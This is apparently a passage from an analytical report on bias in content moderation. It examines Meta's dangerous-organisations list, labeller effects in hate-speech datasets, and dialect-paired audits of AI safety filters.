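Some reference sets name organisations. Meta enforces one on Facebook and Instagram under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which has two tiers. The stricter tier covers terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including those the US government has designated as terrorists or major drug traffickers. Users may report on these groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but may not glorify or support them. If a user's intention is unclear, Meta removes the post by default. The looser tier includes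 armed groups that fight soldiers without intentionally targeting civilians.

Meta's definition of a criminal organisation resembles California's definition of a gang. It requires at least three people who share a name, colours, hand gestures or another recognised sign, and have committed or threatened crimes such as homicide or drug trafficking.

Meta keeps the list secret, but a copy leaked in October 2021. The Intercept's *Revealed* counted more than 4,000 people and groups on it. Nearly 1,000 entries in the terrorism section gave a US sanctions list as their source, and some included passport and phone numbers that also appear on the sanctions list. The crime section was almost entirely American street gangs and Latin American drug cartels, whose members were mostly Black and Latino. Most right-wing American militias, which were almost entirely white, were in a third tier with the lightest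 restrictions.

Facebook replied that it sorted groups by behaviour and that its strictest tiers included more than 250 white supremacist groups, whereas the United Nations, the European Union and five national governments had together designated only 13. If that is right, Facebook's own additions made its list less one-sided than the government lists it drew on. The list's racial make-up alone does not show bias, for the same reasons as with police databases. A better test would apply the strictest tier's definitions to the militias and count how many qualify.

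The entries copied from sanctions lists are clearer evidence that bias can come from how a category is defined. Governments impose sanctions to pursue foreign policy as well as to stop violence, and the leaked list put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company in the same category as the armed group al-Shabab. Under the rules at the time, a moderator who removed a post praising the company's tractors would have been applying the list correctly.

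Facebook had said it had to follow US designations, but a legal analysis in Just Security argued that the company could choose whom to list. According to the *DOI Policy Update 2024* (2024), Meta will not consider removing an organisation from its list while that organisation is designated on any of three US government lists, even if it has given up violence.

There is also evidence that the rules have been too broad. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta had relaxed the policy after acknowledging internally that it removed more speech than intended. After Meta listed the Oromo Liberation Army, an armed group in Ethiopia, users complained that they could not even mention its name (Global Voices, *Facebook's 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations' list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia*, 2021). If Meta removed neutral mentions, it was misapplying its rules, but the complaints alone can't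 show how often this happened.

### When a government changes its list

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian rebel group, led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then became Syria's interim president. Both were in Meta's stricter tier at the time, and during the offensive Meta removed two posts that quoted speeches by HTS leaders.

Meta relaxed its treatment of al-Sharaa before the United States revoked HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation in July 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta told its reviewers in February 2025 to allow his official communications as president, and in May to allow positive references to him, but did not announce either change to users. In October, Meta was still considering whether to remove HTS from its own list.

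HTS remained on another US list of global terrorists, so Meta's 2024 rule still barred the company from removing the group from its own list. The United States took HTS off the US list in August 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years* (2026) and Willkie's *U.S. removes Syria from State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (2026). That removed the obstacle, but Meta's list is secret, so users cannot check whether HTS is still on it. The case is good evidence that a US designation can keep a group on Meta's list. It also shows that Meta can loosen enforcement without waiting for the US government.

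The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the two removed posts broke Meta's rules. A majority still wanted them restored, because Assad's government restricted the press and Syrians needed news of the offensive to stay safe. A minority disagreed because the posts relayed orders to kill. By the majority's standard, drawn from human rights law, these removals were a definition effect.

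Other removals were simple errors. Meta took down a reply that linked to a Wikipedia article about HTS, then admitted the mistake in its *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025). The Oversight Board pointed out that Meta's policy allows neutral discussion of listed groups. The legal database CYRILLA records another Syrian case, in which Meta removed a post that did not refer to any listed organisation or individual. Better reviewing could have prevented these two removals, but not the removal of posts quoting HTS leaders.

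The list also affected the two sides of the war unequally. Meta's policies allow calls for violence against listed groups but forbid them against regular armies. Assad's supporters could therefore post threats against HTS, while HTS supporters could not post the same threats against Assad's army.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to study a representative sample of removals from several armed conflicts. Such a study could show how common each kind of fault is. In December 2025 Meta replied that it would keep consulting experts but did not expect to do formal research on news reporting in conflict areas.

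A second case is more ambiguous. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organisation. The following spring Meta restricted posts that combine the word "antifa" with a "threat signal", according to The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026). Some signals are sensible, such as a statement about bringing a weapon to an event. But references to historic wars also count, so a post comparing antifa with Second World War soldiers could break the rule as written.

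The order of events does not prove that the designation caused the change. Meta had restricted some antifa content since 2020, and it said the new rule also covered the right-wing conspiracy movement QAnon. It did not respond when The Intercept asked whether it had discussed the rule with the Trump administration.

### Gang and terrorist lists inside AI filters

There is strong evidence that social media companies use lists of organisations. EFF, a digital rights group, says Facebook used its leaked list to filter and remove speech, and Meta's software detected one of the two posts quoting HTS leaders. The Oversight Board did not say whether the software matched a name, recognised al-Sharaa's photograph or used a trained classifier.

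The published categories for guardrail models describe conduct and do not name organisations. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence and extremism. Its developers describe training data labelled by people or generated by language models, and do not mention a list of banned groups. There is also no documented link between police gang databases and these filters. Facebook's leaked list included street gangs, but the sources The Intercept identified were a US sanctions list and private terrorism databases.

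Named lists could still affect AI filters in ways that published descriptions don't reveal. An operator can add a private blocklist to a commercial filter. A guardrail could also learn to treat certain groups as banned without receiving a list. Other Qwen models produced many of Qwen3Guard's training labels, so what those models learned about an organisation from the web could have influenced the labels. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by disclosing which named lists each filter uses and where the entries come from, even if they kept the entries secret.

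## Human labels: whose judgement the filter learns

The makers of a blocklist choose every word on it, but most trained classifiers learn what counts as harmful from thousands of decisions by labellers who did not write the policy. Those labellers' habits become part of the reference set.

### From a written rule to a label

A company starts with a written rule, such as a ban on hateful posts. It collects posts and sends them to labellers with instructions, often having several people judge each one. It then reduces their answers to a single label per post, usually by majority vote. The company trains the classifier to reproduce these labels, so if they are skewed, even a classifier that matches them perfectly will have the same skew.

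The definition effect therefore has two possible sources, the rule and the labellers. Let w be the share of a group's posts that break the written rule when people apply it carefully. Then:

r − s = (w − s) + (r − w)

The first term is the effect of the written rule, and the second is the labellers' departure from it. The table adds invented values of w to the earlier example, in which the definition effect was 7 points.

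| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the labels (r) | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Harmful by the written rule (w) | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Harmful by the outside standard (s) | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Effect of the written rule (w − s) | 3 points | 0 points | 3 points |
| Labellers' departures (r − w) | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |

Relabelling the data under the existing rule could remove 4 points of the gap, and improving the rule could remove another 3 if the company relabelled the data again to match.

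Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide only "safe" or "unsafe" labels without detailed guidelines. An auditor of a classifier trained on them therefore has no detailed rule to compare the labels with, and can estimate r and s but not w.

### Relabelling a sample under careful instructions

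To measure r − w, an auditor can take a random sample of each group's posts and randomly assign labellers to either the original instructions or a version that explains the written rule in detail, with examples of hard cases. The difference between the two sets of labels estimates how far the original labelling departed from the rule. Random assignment matters because people hired today may label differently from the original labellers for reasons unrelated to the instructions.

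Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table uses a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
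| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, so labels collected with it probably reflect the labellers' own views. High agreement does not make the detailed guidelines fair, since 20 people can consistently apply a rule that is too broad. But that fault would be in the written guidelines, where outsiders can see it and the company can correct it.

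The auditor also has to ask labellers the right question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people online comments and photographs of clothes, meals and dogs. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, such as obscene language, and the researchers counted any of these features as a violation. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The first method produced more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Classifiers trained on the feature labels also wrongly flagged more items than those trained on the rule labels.

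This kind of fault does not necessarily widen the gap between groups. In a preliminary check, one kind of training label produced higher flag rates than the other, by 13.5% for comments mentioning men and 14.6% for comments mentioning women.

Disagreements between labellers can help locate a fault. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. That broke the rule, and clearer instructions could fix it. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful claim. The rule did not clearly cover this, so the company would have to decide what it wanted before anyone could call those labels wrong.

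### The 2019 study of tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced a racial skew from labels into the classifiers trained on them. They began with two widely used collections of 24,783 and 99,996 tweets, both labelled by paid online workers. They used a dialect model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English.

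This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.355 with "abusive" in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Its correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was −0.06, so the skew there concerned rudeness more than hatred. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly when the researchers removed tweets with a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use harmlessly, so that word alone did not cause the correlation.

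These correlations alone don't show that the labels were unfair. The first collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon, and the second came partly from such a search. The collections may therefore contain an unusual number of offensive tweets in African American English.

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets not labelled "offensive", the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled "abusive", the second marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. These are classifier errors measured against each collection's own labels, so they add to any bias in those labels. Some may be confusions between categories, since a tweet not labelled "offensive" could be labelled "hate speech".

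The classifiers were also more lenient towards White-aligned English. The second classifier passed 30.5% of the White-aligned English tweets that workers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but 4.2% of the tweets in African American English with those labels.

The researchers then ran the first classifier on other tweets. On average, it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive and tweets in White-aligned English 18.5%. They also ran it on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants, most of whom had reported being White or African American. The average was 20.0% for tweets by African American participants and 13.5% for tweets by White participants.

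### Telling raters about dialect

In the last part of the study, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the raters. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two collections and collected five new judgements of each tweet under each of three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table gives the answers for tweets in African American English.

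| What workers saw | Workers | "Yes, offensive to anyone" | "Yes, offensive to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed how often they were offended themselves.

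This is strong evidence that labels depend on what raters know and how they are instructed. It is weaker evidence that knowing the dialect was enough, because workers in the second and third groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them. That sentence gave them guidance on how to judge the words, in addition to information about the dialect. A fourth group that received the sentence but no dialect estimates could have helped separate the two effects.

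The experiment also does not show which labels were right. About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have answered more cautiously because they did not want to seem prejudiced. The researchers did not ask a panel of African American English speakers to judge the tweets. They also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we know that better instructions can change labels, but not how much fairer they would have made the classifier.

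### Five datasets and two groups of raters

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five labelled datasets of 6,909 to 91,951 tweets. They tested the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods ("Black-aligned") and 14.5 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of White neighbourhoods. The table shows one category from each dataset.

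| Dataset and labellers | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio among tweets with "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, the researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Waseem, activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Davidson et al. (2017), paid workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck et al., the researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
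| Founta et al., paid workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because treating this word the same way everywhere still produces more flags for Black-aligned users. The word appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of White-aligned ones. Three of the classifiers put more than 90% of tweets containing it in the category shown, whoever wrote them, much as a blocklist would.

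The words "b*tch" and the variant of the n-word explain only part of the gap. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset marked 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful and 8.4% of White-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it had flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for at most 3.3 of those points. The rest could come from other offensive words, harmless features of the dialect, or real differences in how often the tweets were abusive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the last of these.

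They also warn that activists may be as prone to bias as other labellers, because the activist-labelled data produced a ratio of 2.0. The warning is reasonable, but the datasets also contained different tweets, so a fair comparison would have activists and paid workers label the same ones.

In *Like trainer, like bot*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used Wikipedia discussion comments, each rated for toxicity by ten workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix. Women rated comments as slightly less toxic on average and agreed with one another less than men did.

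| Classifiers trained on | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Changing whose ratings served as the test made a difference of about 4 points, compared with about 1 point for changing whose ratings trained the classifier. The reported rates show more misses by women's standards and little difference in false positives, although Binns and colleagues describe the classifiers as producing more false positives by those standards. The study is modest evidence that a rater's gender matters, and the researchers did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender. It shows that an auditor's choice of test labels can matter more than a developer's choice of training labels.

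### The weakness of guessing dialect by machine

Both 2019 studies relied on a dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They trained it by matching the words in tweets to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where people posted them. Many African Americans do not write in African American English, and some people who do are not African American. Among survey participants whose race Sap and colleagues knew, the model's dialect estimate correlated at only 0.21 with being African American.

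A larger problem, as with the C4 word list, is that the dialect model and the toxicity classifier may respond to the same words, which would exaggerate the gap. This could help explain why the first of Sap and colleagues' classifiers produced a ratio of 2.1 between dialects but only 1.5 between authors grouped by self-reported race. The second ratio could also be smaller because African American authors often tweet in standard English. Either way, the disparity remains when researchers use self-reported race.

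Some researchers still use the 2016 model. *How AI Fails* (2025) selected 10,000 tweets for each dialect from those to which the model gave a probability above 80%. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), recommends having people identify the dialect instead. The annotators in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) say whether they speak the dialect, whether each tweet sounds natural, and whether it contains a word that looks offensive even if the meaning is not. The last question helps an audit distinguish offensive words from offensive meaning.

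Another way to avoid the problem is to use speech from people whose background is known. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested toxicity tools on two collections of interviews and on text from Twitter and YouTube, and still found bias in most of the tools. Researchers can also compare prompts that have the same meaning in different dialects.

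### What studies since 2025 have added

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how members of a group and outsiders judged posts about that group. They recruited 828 Americans to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and Muslim people. Each post received three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often gave the harsher label. The exception was posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw.

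Some of that 27.5% is chance, because two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts, and agreement among the raters was only moderate. The researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from group membership by comparing it with the disagreement between two panels from the same group. The results also may not apply to what people actually post, because a language model wrote the original posts.

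Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts, counting group members' judgements as correct. The model scored 75.2% when trained on members' labels, 74.9% when trained on all the labels, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. The first two scores differ by only two posts. The third is about 19 posts below the first, but the test favoured members' labels by design. These results are weak evidence that members' labels make a better filter by any other standard.

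Raters' beliefs may matter more than their demographic group. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on such raters' labels would flag too much of what Black users write and miss too much of the abuse aimed at them.

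Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, but the labels still depend on which model is used. Oesterling and colleagues asked five models to label replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models apply different thresholds for hatefulness depending on which group a comment targets, with Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 the most sensitive to the group. A filter trained on such a model's labels can learn a different standard for each group without any person having chosen it.

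### When community members flag more: tweets from Chicago

Outsiders, who flagged too much in the studies of dialect, can also flag too little. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) reports this for 1,851 tweets with images, collected from 173 users in the social network of a Chicago gang member who had been killed. The researchers wanted software that could detect aggression and grief in time to prevent violence.

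Two pairs of people labelled the tweets. One pair was a young man from the community and an outreach worker at a violence prevention organisation, both African American. The other was two social work students, one African American and one White, who had weeks of training.

| Labeller | Tweets marked as aggression |
|---|---|
| First student | 2.9% |
| Second student | 4.8% |
| First community expert | 13.4% |
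| Second community expert | 20.3% |

In about 95% of the pairs' disagreements about aggression, the community experts were the ones who saw it. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows support, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. The students were no more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive when it contained a gesture, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed what they were missing.

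The experts did not flag more of everything. When a picture showed a joint and the pairs disagreed about whether the tweet concerned substance use, the students were nearly always the ones who said it did.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the pairs weighed mistakes differently. For the experts, missing a threat could mean that someone they knew was killed. The students may have been reluctant to reinforce stereotypes about Black teenagers. This explanation is plausible, but the pairs also had different instructions, because the researchers deliberately let the experts define aggression for themselves. The experts disagreed with each other on 13.4% of the tweets, and with only two experts and two students, the study can't separate community knowledge from individual habits.

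Context also matters for gang databases. For another paper from the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) hired two formerly gang-involved young men to interpret 185 tweets. The men explained, for example, that clapping hands could refer to a shooting and that an apparent threat could be a song lyric. The researchers also warn that a user who claims gang membership online may be posturing. New York police had accepted such claims, and sometimes emojis, as admissions of membership. A reader with local knowledge might find threats the police had missed and clear people the police had listed.

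The right label also depends on how it will be used. A false alarm does little harm compared with a missed threat if it leads to a visit from an outreach worker, but it is much more serious if the same label puts a teenager on a police list. Labels collected for one purpose may therefore be a poor reference set for another.

### Choosing an outside standard

An auditor has at least five possible standards to choose from, and the Chicago tweets also show how much depends on that choice. After the researchers merged each pair's labels, the students had marked 6.7% of the tweets as aggressive and the experts 23.6%. Judged by the other group's labels, a filter that copied the students would miss a great deal, and one that copied the experts would flag far too much.

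**Expert panels** can learn a detailed rule and apply it consistently, and an auditor can convene one quickly. But experts have their own views about what counts as harm. In the chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, the experts considered it safe for a chatbot to change the subject. Some raters disagreed, and the researchers thought their objection was reasonable.

**Members of the affected community** are more likely to recognise reclaimed words, local references and veiled insults, but it is hard to decide who is affected. When a filter removes Black users' posts as sexist, it affects both those users and the women the rule protects, and some people belong to both groups.

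**A representative sample** of the public appeals on democratic grounds because no single group sets the standard. It is expensive because each post needs dozens or hundreds of raters to represent public opinion. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 raters that covered only 15 posts. A majority vote can also override what a minority knows. Suppose 12 of 100 raters speak a dialect and all of them recognise a post as harmless. If 53 of the other 88 call it harmful, the majority label is "harmful". Publishing the full split of votes avoids this.

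**A legal definition** is public, and courts can settle disputes about it. It still leaves room for interpretation, as Röttger and colleagues point out, and it varies between countries. It is also too narrow for many filters, because a company may reasonably want to remove insults that are legal.

Observed harm comes closest to what a filter is supposed to prevent. The Wikipedia raters judged whether a comment would make them leave a discussion, and researchers could check whether people actually left. For threats, they could look for later violence. But serious harm is rare and hard to trace to one post, and police records of it depend on where officers look. A filter may also have prevented the harm by removing the post.

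For most filters that remove posts, two panels are a sensible minimum, one of people whose posts the filter flags and one of people the rule protects. Both should see the same posts and answer the same question. If the panels disagree, the company can see a conflict it has to resolve, which a single panel could hide.

### Reporting results under several standards

An auditor should choose the standards before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that gives a convenient answer, and then publish a row for each standard. The table continues the invented example, in which the gap in r is 8 points and the gap in w is 4. It leaves out observed harm because there would probably be too few proven cases to compare.

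| Outside standard | Harmful, group A | Harmful, group B | Underlying difference | Effect of written rule | Labellers' departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose posts are flagged | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| People whom the rule protects | 10% | 5% | 5 points | −1 point | 4 points |
| Expert panel | 8% | 5% | 3 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Representative sample | 9% | 5% | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
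| Legal definition | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 4 points | 4 points |

As before, the written rule's effect on the gap depends on the choice of standard, here ranging from −1 to 4 points. By the protected group's standard, the rule does not increase the gap, so the company and its critics would have to argue about which standard to use, which is a question of values.

Some findings are not relative, however. The labellers' departures stay at 4 points in every row because they depend only on the company's own rule. They and the 3 points of net classifier error make up 7 of the 11 points in the original gap, and the company cannot dismiss them as a difference of opinion about harm. It could dispute them if its rule were too vague for careful readers to agree on w, but then it would need to write a clearer rule.

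Agreement between the standards on individual posts can narrow the dispute further. Suppose 350 of group A's posts and 30 of group B's are labelled harmful but are harmless under all five standards. Anyone defending those labels would need a sixth standard and a reason to prefer it. The auditor can publish these posts separately from those on which the standards disagree, so that the company can correct the labels on these while people argue about the disputed ones.

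## Testing the classifier with the same meaning in different dialects

Auditors can find some classifier errors without settling which posts are harmful. They write two versions of a text that mean the same thing in different dialects, then run both through the filter. Any rule that doesn't mention dialect should give both versions the same verdict, so if the filter flags only one, it has made at least one error under that rule. Matched pairs also keep the topic constant, which studies comparing different people's tweets could not do.

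### Writing the pairs and checking their meaning

Kim and colleagues used 4,616 prompts for image generators, all in standard American English. Of these, 2,400 described harmless scenes such as meals, animals and landscapes, and 2,216 came from a benchmark of risky prompts. The language model GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English, which produced 23,080 pairs of standard and dialect prompts. The researchers dropped any prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to translate into one or more of the dialects, so the most graphic prompts are under-represented.

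Translation can change how harmful a text is. According to *Lost in Localization*, most standard translation models soften harmful text or mistranslate local slang. Its benchmark covers Singaporean English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language professionals wrote or chose the model translations, and a separate group of experts rated a sample of the results.

Kim and colleagues relied on software instead. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, and the researchers compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's moderation filter classified both texts the same way in 98.9% of cases, and a model trained to compare meanings rated 98.5% of the pairs as having the same content. This is a reasonable check for lost content, but it can't show that the dialect was realistic, because a translator can turn even a clumsy imitation of a dialect back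 into good standard English.

A pair can also fail because one version adds something. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open chatbots an instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English. The standard version asked for a one-sentence response, but the dialect versions also opened with a greeting and said that the user needed help. Any difference in the chatbots' answers could come partly from those additions.

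### Comparing paired decisions

The counts below are invented, for 1,000 harmless pairs.

| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Standard version passed | 60 | 840 |

The filter flags 10% of the standard versions and 14% of the dialect versions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 80 pairs with different verdicts. The filter flags only the dialect version in 60 of these pairs and only the standard version in 20. If dialect made no difference, the pairs would split about evenly. The auditor squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a result of 20 or more less than once in 100,000 tests.

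This shortcut is less reliable when few pairs differ, so auditors often switch to an exact calculation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the usual exact version too cautious and favoured a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. If only five pairs differ and the filter flags the dialect version in all five, the probability of a result this lopsided is 6.25% under the exact version and 3.1% under the mid-p version, which is below the usual 5% limit.

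McNemar's test detects only whether the filter flags one version of the pairs more often than the other. If, out of 1,000 pairs, the filter flagged 100 only in standard English and another 100 only in dialect, the test statistic would be zero, even though the filter had treated a fifth of the pairs inconsistently. Auditors should therefore publish all four counts.

### Three filters and five dialects

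Kim and colleagues tested three text filters. NSFW-T is the open-source classifier that gave a higher score to the photograph of an unmade bed when the prompt was in dialect. LatentGuard compares each prompt with a list of harmful concepts and flags it if the match is close enough. OpenAI's moderation filter scores a text separately for each of several kinds of harm.

| | NSFW-T: false positive rate | NSFW-T: harmful prompts caught | LatentGuard: false positive rate | LatentGuard: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
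|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's filter had almost no false positives, flagging between 2 and 6 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety. Its low catch rate makes the filter look worse than it is, because the labels came from the benchmark rather than OpenAI's policy. Of the 2,216 "harmful" prompts, 795 concerned logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which many safety filters don't try to block, so the change in catch rate between dialects is more informative than the rate itself.

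The largest change was in NSFW-T, which flagged 374 harmless prompts in standard English and 1,050 in Chicano English. That difference is far too big to be chance. Kim and colleagues report the rates but not the four paired counts for each comparison. Even in the least favourable case, where NSFW-T never flagged both versions of a prompt, the McNemar's test statistic would be about 321.

Pairing the prompts matters more when the effect is small. OpenAI's filter caught 665 harmful prompts in standard English and 596 in African American English. If the two sets of prompts were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Because the prompts were paired, Kim and colleagues could put that probability below 0.1%.

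NSFW-T also failed in different ways for different dialects. In African American English, its false positive rate and its catch rate both rose by about 16 or 17 points, roughly the effect of lowering the threshold for that dialect. In Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 points and the catch rate by less than 5, so the filter became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Jamaican English, it improved slightly on both measures. No single change to the threshold would fix the errors in every dialect. *How AI Fails* reports a similar problem with another toxicity model, whose false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

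To test whether the image generator also contributed to the problem, Kim and colleagues ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards. Dialect barely changed how harmful the pictures were. They then added PromptGuard, a safeguard that attaches a learned safety instruction to the prompt. With PromptGuard, pictures drifted away from the request for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, but for 40% to 50% in the dialects. With a safeguard that steers the picture as it forms, the share stayed below 1%. The measure of drift is crude because it also counts changes in style or layout, but the pattern suggests that the problem is in how these systems process text.

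### Why the opposite directions matter

LatentGuard caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, while OpenAI's filter caught 3 points fewer on the same texts. This disagreement is evidence that the translations did not simply make the prompts more or less harmful. A change in meaning could still explain part of the pattern, because the two filters cover different harms.

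The back-translation check also limits how much a change in meaning could explain. The model that compared meanings classified 93.2% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English as unchanged, the lowest share for any dialect. If all the others had become harmful in translation, they would account for about 7 of the 28 points. OpenAI's 3-point drop is less certain. That filter's verdicts changed on 2.2% of the harmful prompts after two translations, so softened wording could explain a good part of the drop.

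The direction of a filter's bias also determines who is harmed and what would help. NSFW-T is more likely to block harmless prompts from speakers of African American English, while OpenAI's filter protects these speakers slightly less. Raising thresholds would ease the first problem and worsen the second. Averages can also hide these differences, since NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by about 9 points on average across the five dialects but fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English.

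LatentGuard's false positive rate on harmless prompts more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. This is a clearer fault than the one Kim and colleagues describe when they say that it "over-flags" harmful prompts in dialect, since the classifier is meant to flag harmful prompts.

Detection is also weaker in some dialects of other languages. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that researchers generally test guardrails by language, without separating regional varieties. When Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's filter on two such varieties, its catch rate fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives did not reliably change.

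Haq and Saldías found that the two chatbots they tested almost never refused when the instruction was in dialect. The lower refusal rate was partly an improvement, because the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences and many refusals would have been unnecessary. But the answers were also more negative about sensitive subjects such as religion and politics.

### A control for unfamiliar text

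A filter might react to any text that differs from its training data, not just dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each misspelled prompt differed from the original about as much as the dialect translation did, as measured with CLIP, a model that turns text into numbers. They averaged the results over five sets of typos. The table shows changes from standard English in percentage points.

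| Filter and measure | Dialect | Change in dialect | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false positives | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, false positives | African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, false positives | African American English | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmful prompts caught | African American English | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | African American English | −3.1 | −1.2 |
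| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 |

The typo control is convincing evidence that unfamiliar spelling did not cause NSFW-T's extra false positives. But typos reproduced most of LatentGuard's extra false positives in African American English and about 60% of OpenAI's drop in Jamaican English, so Kim and colleagues' description of the effect of typos as negligible overall is too strong.

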